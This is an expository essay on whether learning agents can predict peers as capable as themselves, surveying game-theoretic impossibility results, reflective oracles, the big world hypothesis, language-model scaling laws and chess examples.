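*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) shows how much repetition in a sequence can help a predictor. Its algorithm divides the sequence into pieces, each the longest possible copy of something that appeared earlier. To predict the next symbol, it finds every earlier place that matches the current piece so far and chooses the symbol that followed most often. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those places, so if a sequence of n symbols divides into m pieces, the algorithm makes at most m × (1 + log₂ n) mistakes. Its memory grows only in proportion to m log n.

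One example is the Fibonacci word, which starts with the blocks 0 and 01 and forms each new block by joining the previous two: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Its first million symbols divide into 29 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes. The algorithm also uses computing time efficiently, unlike Legg's predictors. But its limit on mistakes is strong only for highly repetitive sequences, and an agent's behavior may have a different kind of structure.

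Neural networks are also a very restricted kind of automaton. A network with a million bits of working memory could have 2^1,000,000 states, and learning an arbitrary automaton of that size would be infeasible. But a network's weights determine all its transitions, so if the architecture is known and the weights take up b bits, there are at most 2^b possible networks. If the network is deterministic, a predictor that always follows the majority of the candidate networks still consistent with what it has observed would make at most b mistakes. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, that is 16 billion mistakes, although no real computer could run all the candidates.

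Randomness can make even a tiny agent impossible to predict better than chance. If a single-state automaton picks each move by flipping a fair coin, no predictor will average more than 50% accuracy, even one that models the automaton exactly.

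## Agents that predict one another

When a learner models a peer, the peer may also be modeling the learner. Each then acts partly on what it expects the other to do, so a prediction can change the behavior it was meant to predict. In distillation, by contrast, the teacher stays the same while the student learns, and the automata in the previous section followed rules fixed before the game began.

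### Two deterministic players cannot both be right

In matching pennies, call the player who wins when the coins match the matcher and the other player the mismatcher. Suppose both play deterministically. Each predicts the other's next move, then makes the move that wins if the prediction is right. There are four possible cases:

| Matcher predicts | Mismatcher predicts | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Wrong prediction |
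|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Matcher's |
| Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Mismatcher's |
| Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails | Mismatcher's |
| Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Matcher's |

Exactly one player predicts wrongly in each round, so the two players' error rates add up to 100%. A player can reduce its errors by becoming exponentially larger than its opponent, as in the finite-automata theorems, but giving both players more capacity does not change the total.

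This rules out realizability for at least one of the players. If each player's prior gave positive probability to the other's actual strategy (a "grain of truth"), Bayesian updating would eventually make both players' predictions correct, which is impossible here. Making the players larger cannot give both of them a grain of truth, although making a student larger can make its teacher realizable when the student was too small.

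The contradiction disappears if both players flip fair coins, because each can then correctly assign a probability of one half to the other playing heads. But a player that maximizes its expected winnings has no reason to flip a coin unless both moves look equally good. Most of the results below depend on whether such ties can occur.

### What follows from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer showed that rational players come to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives the other's strategy some positive probability, however small (a "grain of truth"). By the bound in the opening section, a player that gives the other's strategy a probability of one in a million loses at most 13.8 nats over the whole game. On average, its forecast can therefore be off by 0.01 nats or more in at most about 1,400 rounds, even if the game never ends.

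The survey article *Belief Learning* adds that the forecasts need to become accurate only for situations that arise. A player may wrongly believe forever that its opponent would retaliate against a certain move, because it never makes the move and so never sees the response. So even when its beliefs contain a grain of truth, a learner can predict everything a peer does and still have a wrong model of the peer.

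### Four conditions that conflict

Kalai and Lehrer assumed a grain of truth without showing how players could come to have one. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized a result from 1997 showing how hard this is. Suppose each player regards a certain set of strategies as possible for the other. The theorem concerns four conditions on these two sets:

- learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each comes to forecast the other's next move accurately;
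- caution and symmetry: each set includes simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and counterparts of the strategies in the other set;
- purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some minimum probability;
- consistency: each player has a best response to its own beliefs, or something very close to one, among the strategies the other player regards as possible.

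Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no beliefs satisfy all four conditions. Fictitious play, a simple method, shows how the last condition can fail. Each player assumes that the other is flipping a coin with an unknown bias, and estimates the bias from past moves. If the opponent has played heads three times in five rounds, a player that began with no opinion puts the chance of heads at 4/7. Unless the estimate is exactly one half, the best response in matching pennies is to choose one side for certain. Each player therefore predicts random play from an opponent who is not playing randomly. In an earlier draft, Nachbar (2003) writes that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

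The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Take any deterministic strategy the matcher might use in matching pennies. By caution and symmetry, the matcher must consider it possible that the mismatcher is playing the same strategy with the moves swapped, in which case the matcher would lose every round. Learnability implies the matcher would eventually foresee these losses. It could then do better by flipping a coin, so the original strategy was not a best response.

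This rules out every deterministic strategy in the set as a best response. A randomizing strategy is optimal only if all the moves it mixes are equally good. Its deterministic variant would then be optimal too, but by purity this variant is in the set, so its evil twin rules it out. The set therefore contains no best response, and consistency fails.

According to *Belief Learning*, caution, symmetry and purity hold if both players' sets contain all strategies up to the same standard limit on complexity. The limit could be a memory of k rounds, a finite automaton or any computer program. For example, if each player believes that the other remembers only k rounds, its best response requires remembering more than k. Equal limits correspond to a learner among peers of its own size. Unequal limits don't necessarily help. Nachbar notes that consistency also fails if one set contains all deterministic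 finite automata and the other all deterministic computer programs.

Nachbar's theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, but not the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the best move in a single round. Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is stronger than necessary, since players can reach equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play rather than every strategy in the set. Under this weaker condition, learnability and consistency are compatible in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games.

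### Opponents with unknown payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for snacks and drinks, and neither knows how much the other values each prize.

Suppose the mismatcher wins a drink for playing tails against heads and a bag of chips for playing heads against tails, and for simplicity we ignore any penalty for losing. If the mismatcher thinks the matcher will play heads with probability 0.4, tails is worth 0.4 times the value of the drink and heads is worth 0.6 times the value of the chips. The two moves are equally good only if the drink is worth exactly 1.5 times as much as the chips.

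The forecast of 0.4 can depend only on the mismatcher's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4^10 (about a million) possible histories, and so at most that many possible forecasts. Each forecast produces a tie at only one exact ratio of values. If the values come from a continuous range, the chance that their ratio ever equals one of these is zero, even over infinitely many rounds. The players therefore never randomize, and at least one of them makes a bad forecast in every round.

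This argument, which James Jordan had used in 1993, assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead. If both players forecast well, neither can expect to profit much at the other's expense, because each can roughly break even by flipping a coin. A player who was nearly certain to choose one side would let the other profit. Both must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires their payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, and the probability of that is zero.

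The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. If the payoffs of such a game are changed by small random amounts, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of its forecasts does not converge to zero. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

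A player can fail by this standard even when it forecasts as well as its information allows. Suppose it gives heads a probability of one half when the opponent's private payoffs guarantee heads. The forecast has an error of 0.69 nats relative to the opponent's actual strategy, but to someone who doesn't know those payoffs, the opponent's moves may look like coin flips. *Belief Learning* explains that players learn more about each other's payoffs as the game goes on, but never enough to determine the next move.

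The theorem also requires exact optimization. A player that randomizes between almost equally good moves does not need an exact tie, so the argument no longer applies. Payoffs must have unlimited precision too. If they came from a finite list, as numbers stored in a computer do, exact ties could have a positive probability.

### An oracle that answers at random

A program could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. If the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

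The oracle is given a program, which may flip coins, along with an input and a number p. It must answer yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p, and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds. When a program might run forever without an output, the oracle treats the missing probability as if it belonged to one of the possible outputs.

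The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some queries at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program would make a definite yes or no false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

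A player can also use the oracle to choose its best move. It first works out the expected values of heads and tails on a scale from 0 to 1, then writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than one half and plays heads if the answer is yes. The oracle's answer selects the better move, or a random one if the two are equally good.

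The odds in a tie depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the matcher wins 1 for matching on heads and 0.5 for matching on tails, while the mismatcher wins 1 for any mismatch. If the players know each other's programs, the mismatcher plays heads one third of the time in their only equilibrium, because the matcher's two moves are equally good only at that rate. The oracle must therefore answer yes to the mismatcher's question one third of the time. Its random answers thus have odds that are consistent with every player's reasoning about the others.

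### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used as their hypothesis class every environment that a program can generate with access to one fixed reflective oracle. They showed that it contains a grain of truth in three steps:

1. The programs can be put in a list, so a Bayesian agent can give each of them a positive probability.
2. The agent's combined prediction, averaged over all the programs, is itself something that a program with the oracle can compute.
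3. A program with the oracle can also compute a best response to that prediction, by the method above.

The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind. The class also covers every strategy an ordinary computer program could follow.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that the corresponding class of strategies meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. They describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move that the t-th program on the list would make, then makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class differs from it in at least one round, so the class contains no deterministic variant of it. Deterministic best responses exist but typically lie outside the class.

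Wyeth and colleagues also fully prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach equilibrium in any known repeated game. They say the 2016 paper did not correctly provide a full proof. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads about half the time.

This does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never computable. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

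A grain of truth is not enough for good play if the players don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always plays heads. Both have a grain of truth and could do better, but each begins almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever tests this belief. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having an agent pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each one is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

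No computer program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, though there is no general way to tell how close the current guesses are. At stage k, the program proposes answers to the first k questions with a precision of 2^−k, runs the programs in those questions for k steps each to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds any. At stage 10 there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers.

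All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. One consistent set of oracle answers has both keeping left, and another has both keeping right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each may be certain what the other will do and be wrong. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for real players, but suggest it might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture.

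### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world. Each hypothesis is a universe, represented as a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about which strategy it is running. A variant of the reflective oracle ensures that the hypothesis class contains universes with other agents of the same kind.

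The agent starts with a simplicity prior, which gives a universe a weight of roughly 2^−K if its shortest program has K bits. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. A universe with two unrelated agents of this length needs about 2,000 bits for the pair. If both agents run the same algorithm, the pair needs only one description, or little more than 1,000 bits. The prior therefore gives the matching pair nearly 2^1,000 times the weight of any particular unrelated pair. This doesn't make similarity certain, because there can be nearly 2^1,000 unrelated partners, and their combined weight may be comparable to that of the matching one.

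The paper proves that a prior of this kind always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment, including other agents, and that for some pairs the link can be arbitrarily strong. An agent can then treat its own behavior as evidence of what similar agents will do. (Measured similarity between language models also helps one model predict another.)

This kind of reasoning can change an agent's decision. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability s, its expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting yields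 more whatever the other does. The paper replies that an agent inside the universe it predicts is not intervening from outside, so it should take into account what its own choice reveals about the other's.

The paper calls its agents "directly analogous" to present foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data that companies adapt to many tasks. Both predict sequences that can include actions as well as observations. A transformer trained on records of agents that predict one another also avoids endless recursion, because it predicts without simulating the other agents. Written reasoning could improve an imperfect prediction by adding computation, though it adds no new observations. The paper also suggests that many agents built on the same foundation model might coordinate with little communication by recognizing their similarity.

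These are analogies, and the paper notes that the two kinds of system learn very differently. Its ideal agents update a prior over all possible universes using one unbroken history. Foundation models adjust their weights on batches of separate examples, then adapt to the current context as they run. It is an open problem whether such training can reliably produce the same kind of prediction, especially when other agents keep changing.

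### Learners with finite compute

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that its agents are incomputable and that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth. It leaves open whether predictions would then get only slightly worse or fail badly, and how agents could reach approximately consistent predictions without a shared oracle that fixes the answers in advance.

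Finite learners can sometimes predict each other well without a grain of truth. *Belief Learning* reports that a version of fictitious play in which players optimize only approximately converges to near-equilibrium play in every zero-sum game. In matching pennies, each player ends up playing heads about half the time and expecting the other to do the same. While they are learning, each player wrongly assumes that the other is flipping a coin with a fixed bias, when the odds actually change with the history of play. Their forecasts still become nearly correct, and each player needs to store little more than a count of the other's moves.

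Such success depends on the game. *Belief Learning* also describes Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's result that, for every learning rule that has limited memory and ignores the other players' payoffs, there are games in which play fails to converge to equilibrium.

Another approach allows incomplete hypotheses. *fixed points in mortal population games* presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which agents may have partial models of the world, as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem. A partial model can specify some features of a peer's behavior and leave the rest open, so it can be true even if the learner is too small to represent the peer completely.

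## Whether peers that grow with the learner stay out of its reach

A learner that is too small to represent a peer might become able to do so by growing. If its peers grow at the same pace, however, the problem may return at every size. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The learner's environment contains peers.
2. A learner cannot hold an exact model of a system as complex as itself and also of the rest of the world.
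3. The peers gain capacity as fast as the learner does.

If all three are true, realizability never holds, however much the learner grows. This rules out only exact models of the peers, so the learner's errors could still be small or harmless.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's 2024 paper *The Big World Hypothesis* makes a claim close to the first two premises. According to Javed's 2023 talk for Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the best way to act. Sutton connects this to peers in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says the world is far more complex than any agent and that "this is obvious because the world contains many other agents." He gives the example of the investors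 interviewing him, whose thoughts matter to him but could not be learned from simulated data. He concludes that an agent must rely on severe approximations and keep learning so that they suit the part of the world it is in.

Alex Lewandowski and colleagues expressed the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!* by placing the agent inside its environment. Their environments can run any computer program, and the same local rule applies everywhere in them. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. An agent is a pattern occupying a finite number of cells, and the rest of the grid is its environment.

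Lewandowski and colleagues prove that capacity limits every such agent. A finite number of cells has a finite number of states, so there are behaviors the agent cannot produce. With ten cells it has at most 1,024 states, so without outside input it can't produce a pattern that takes more than 1,024 steps to repeat. Looking further ahead also requires information about more cells. A cell's next color depends on a square of nine cells, and its color two steps ahead depends on 25. Its color 50 steps ahead depends on 10,201, more than an agent made of 10,000 cells could store cell by cell.

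The proof does not involve peers, and it shows only that some behaviors exceed the agent's capacity. An agent on an otherwise blank grid would have little trouble predicting its surroundings. The second premise follows from the theorem only if we also assume that peers behave in ways too complex to summarize.

Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that an agent should never stop learning. They prove this for agents that maximize a quantity they call interactivity. In practice, they measure it as the prediction errors of a frozen predictor minus those of a predictor that keeps learning. If the second predictor stops learning too, the difference is zero by definition, so the conclusion depends heavily on their choice of interactivity as the goal.

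Limited capacity alone does not give an agent a reason to keep learning. As Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, an agent might lose nothing by ceasing to learn if everything in its history were equally informative about the future. Suppose an agent can remember 1,000 of the million facts in its world, and each fact is equally likely to matter next. Replacing an old fact with a new one then gains nothing. Replacement helps when some facts matter more at certain times. This is likely among peers, since the peer a learner deals with today will often be there tomorrow.

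### Can a part describe the whole?

Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent's models have to fit inside its world, but a part can sometimes contain an exact description of the whole. Many fractals, for instance, contain perfect miniature copies of themselves. They can because they have infinite detail, and part of an infinite set can have as many elements as the whole set, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. A computer's memory is finite, so any part of it holds fewer bits than the whole.

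Even in a finite world, though, an agent's program can contain a complete program for the world, because two programs can behave identically and differ greatly in length. Suppose a world's program has 1,000 lines, and 100 of them are a compact version of the agent. That version is too short to contain the world's program. But the agent might also have a 1,100-line version, which includes all 1,000 lines of the world's program and another 100 for using them. If the two versions behave identically, the longer one is also a correct description of the agent.

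This model is difficult for the agent to run because it contains the agent, which consults its own model of the world, which contains the agent again. The agent has to leave most of this nesting unexpanded and work out only the parts it needs.

A big world can have a short description. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible color combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet Rule 110 can run any computer program, and an agent that sees only some of the cells has to predict them without knowing what is coming from the rest. When the researchers trained neural networks to do this, deeper networks made smaller errors, but the improvement was gradual.

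The second premise is therefore too strong as a claim about storage. It is more plausible as a claim about computing time and missing observations, because a learner can't work out in advance everything that a peer and the rest of the world will do.

### Distinct peers and copies of one model

A network would need all of its weights to copy a peer with the same architecture. That would leave no capacity for anything else, which is a problem unless the peer's knowledge of the world is all the network needs. The problem gets worse with more peers, but how much worse depends on how different they are.

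A learner with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 gigabytes of weights. Ten unrelated peers of that size have 20 gigabytes in total. If the peers are ten versions of one model, each with 1% of its weights changed, storing the original and the changes takes about 2.2 gigabytes. Ten exact copies need only the original 2 gigabytes plus their contexts, the text each copy is given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 0.2 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights.

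If the learner is a copy of the same model as its peers, it already has their weights. It can predict a peer by running itself on the peer's context, so a thousand more copies would give it very little more to store. This is the clearest exception to the second premise, and it still holds if the shared model grows.

Shared weights don't save computation in the same way. Predicting what ten copies will do in ten different contexts still takes about ten runs, and a learner no faster than its peers can't finish them all before the peers act. If a peer is also running a copy of the learner to predict what it will do, the two simulations may recurse endlessly, a problem that reflective oracles avoid.

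A peer's context may also be private. Two copies of a model can behave in opposite ways because one is told to bargain hard and the other to settle quickly. A learner that has the peer's weights but not its instructions is missing far less information than one that has neither, but the missing instructions may determine what the peer does next.

The exception also holds only while the copies stay the same. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's interview that the weights of large language models never change while they run, which he regards as a serious defect. He expects people to copy intelligent robots and let each copy keep learning. The copies would start with identical weights and then diverge, so a learner would need to track more and more differences.

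Frozen weights also affect the third premise. A learner that keeps growing will eventually have enough capacity to represent any particular model that has stopped growing. The premise is more plausible for the whole population of peers, because the computing power and methods that enlarge one learner are usually available to others, and newer models keep joining the frozen ones.

### A calculation for models that grow together

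Scaling laws for language models allow a rough calculation of what happens when two models grow at the same pace. The best-known law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, often called Chinchilla after the language model they trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the study's data points from a color-coded chart and fitted the law again:

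loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With unlimited data the last term disappears. For a billion parameters, the middle term is 482.01 / 1,350, or 0.357 nats per token, and for 10 billion it is 482.01 / 3,006, or 0.160. The larger model's loss is therefore lower by 0.197 nats. The table repeats the calculation for larger pairs, always with a ratio of ten to one:

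| Smaller model's parameters | Larger model's parameters | Difference in loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.197 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.088 |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.040 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.018 |

Each time both models grow tenfold, the difference falls to 45% of its previous value, so it approaches zero without reaching it. On this measure, a learner that stayed a tenth the size of its peers would get steadily closer to them.

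The direction of this result is more certain than the figures. The original models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so every row after the first extends the law well beyond its data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fit had stopped too early, but its constants for model size give almost the same differences, 0.195 and 0.089 in the first two rows. If the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter instead of unlimited data, the first two differences would roughly double, to 0.40 and 0.18, and would still shrink.

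The exponent on N determines how fast the difference shrinks, and it depends on how one counts parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the law after adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters from every model's count, a drastic change given that the smallest model had only 42 million. Smaller discrepancies can arise when researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that represent individual tokens. The exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, so the difference shrinks in every case, but tenfold growth would leave 63% of it at the lower value and 33% at the higher.

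### Why the calculation is only suggestive

Two models can have the same loss even when the KL divergence between them is not zero. Suppose a coin is fair, one model gives heads a probability of 40% and another gives it 60%. Both have a loss of 0.714 nats per flip, but the KL divergence from one to the other is 0.081 nats. The scaling law likewise gives any two models of equal size and training the same loss, although their predictions may differ on many tokens.

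The models in the calculation also learn from the same unchanging text. According to the refitted law, their losses approach a common floor of 1.82 nats per token, which is the text's own randomness. A model near that floor must predict probabilities close to the text's true ones, so two such models must nearly agree. (The distillation scaling law also lets a student's loss approach its teacher's, but the researchers built that limit into the formula.) The models converge because they learn from the same text, and peers may not have anything similar in common. Peers pursue goals and respond to one another, and their behavior may become more varied as they grow.

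The figures are also averages per token. If larger models write longer texts, the total difference over a text can rise even as the difference per token falls. With the refitted exponent, the total rises if models ten times as large write texts more than about 2.2 times as long.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by defining an agent's error as the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of its next observation and the probabilities it predicts. They call a world big if the best possible agent's error falls as a power of its capacity. In the simplest case, an agent needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth, and no finite capacity brings the error to zero. But the world in their definition does not grow, and its observations don't depend on what the agent does.

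A learner's error can stay constant as it grows if its peers grow in proportion. In Neyman's formula for opponents that repeat a fixed list of random moves, accuracy depends only on the ratio of the predictor's memory to the length of the list. A predictor with half the memory it needs is wrong 11% of the time, and this rate stays the same if the list and the memory both grow tenfold. These opponents gain new, arbitrary behavior in proportion to their size, whereas a growing language model gets closer to text that already exists. Real peers probably change in both ways as they grow.

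If a peer reacts to the learner's predictions, growing may not help the learner at all. Two deterministic players trying to outguess each other in matching pennies can't both be right, and if they grow equally, neither gains the exponential advantage in size that Ben-Porath's theorems require. The case for peers staying out of reach is strongest here, because it requires only that the peer can anticipate the learner's predictions and has a reason to prove them wrong, even if the learner has capacity to spare.

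A peer can change in ways that help the learner rather than defeat it. *The World Is Bigger!* tested an agent in which one part chose actions and another tried to predict them. Training rewarded the first part for actions that a frozen copy of the predictor would get wrong but that a predictor still learning could get right. When the first part was a deep linear network, it learned to produce slowly shifting waves, which a simple predictor could follow for a while but had to keep relearning. Making this network wider or deeper increased the benefit of continued learning, even though the predictor stayed the same simple kind. The usual nonlinear networks produced no such pattern.

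The predictor followed the actions without ever reaching a final correct model of them, which is roughly what Sutton recommends for a learner in a big world. But training had made those actions easy to follow, and a learner can't count on peers with conflicting goals to make theirs easy to follow.

### Foreseeing the outcome but not the moves

A learner can sometimes predict the outcome of a peer's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives two examples in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. In the first, Garry Kasparov plays chess against a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for either of them, his own guess at the best one. He still expects Kasparov to win. In the second, a friend drives him to the airport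 through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

To make the second forecast, the passenger needs to believe that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to reach the airport and knows the city. He does not need a map, or even to know where the journey starts. These beliefs take up almost no capacity compared with a model of the friend's mind, and they would work just as well if the friend were far more intelligent than the passenger.

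Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same idea to Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Its programmers had its complete code but could not foresee its moves in their heads. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves. They could still foresee that it would try to win. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

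An observer can forecast the result of a game much more accurately than its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves in each position, and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. The observer's surprise is 3.0 nats per move, or 120 nats over 40 moves. If the same observer gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of winning and it wins, the surprise at the result is only 0.05 nats.

The second forecast does not follow from the first. Arbital describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but RandomBlue is much weaker. Suppose that in every position only one move keeps a winning advantage, Deep Blue always finds it, and the observer gives it a probability of 80%. RandomBlue would then get through 40 moves without a mistake only about once in 7,500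 games. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is also probably a strong one that the observer overlooked, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This creates a problem for any learner that predicts peers one step at a time, as a language model does. If it forecasts a stronger player's game by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions, it in effect simulates RandomBlue. It may then forecast a loss for a player that nearly always wins, even if its probabilities for each move are well calibrated. To forecast the result correctly, it also needs an estimate of what the player can achieve.

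### Networks that copy chess engines

Chess also offers a test of how much exact copying matters. Anian Ruoss and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained transformers to copy Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. The networks learned from positions in 10 million games to estimate the value Stockfish gives each move. Stockfish searches many possible continuations before it moves, but the networks did not search. The largest, with 270 million parameters, did not copy Stockfish perfectly, but it still reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

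If predicting a player's moves perfectly would make one as strong as that player, predicting them well might make one nearly as strong, and this result fits that expectation. The network's differences from Stockfish evidently did not make it lose most of its games against people. An inexact copy of a skilled peer can therefore be very useful to a learner, as it was for many of the distilled students.

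The experiment tests Yudkowsky's point only indirectly, because the network forecast the value of moves and not the result of a game between two players. It also had millions of games to learn from and a teacher that did not change, while a learner among peers may have neither.

A strong player's actions may also be more predictable than Yudkowsky's point suggests. According to Arbital, the best play in a very simple, closed domain may already be known, so no amount of intelligence makes a player surprising. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a perfect player's choices are easy to work out. Something similar may explain why stronger language models were no harder to predict in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Their questions had yes-or-no answers, and a predictor that worked out the right answer had a good chance of matching a strong model.

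### When knowing the outcome is enough

A forecast based on relative strength does not get worse as the players improve. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player who is 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. If both players gain 1,000 points, the forecast is still 91%, however much harder their moves become to predict. An observer needs only the two ratings to make it. The amount a learner needs to know about its peers may therefore not grow with their complexity, which is the best reason to think it can cope with peers that grow as fast as it does.

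People who cooperate can often predict the outcome of a peer's work without knowing how the peer will achieve it. A passenger can plan the rest of the day without knowing the driver's route, and an employer can rely on an expert without understanding the expert's methods. In such cases, the peer's skill makes the outcome more predictable, because a more skilled driver is more likely to arrive. Further growth by both sides would make the prediction more reliable.

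The forecast depends on knowing what the peer wants, and a learner without realizability may get that wrong. A passenger who is mistaken about the driver's destination will be more wrong the better the driver is. Past results give some evidence about goals, and Arbital suggests that one could recognize the purpose of parts of an alien machine, such as its cables, without knowing what the whole machine was for. But a peer that benefits from hiding its goals can make its past results misleading.

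Predicting a peer is harder still when its goals conflict with the learner's. Knowing that Kasparov will win does not help his opponent choose a move, because the opponent needs some idea of how Kasparov will reply. The confident forecast was possible only because the other grandmaster was weaker. Two equally strong peers with opposing goals can each expect to score 50% against the other, and this does not change if both improve equally.
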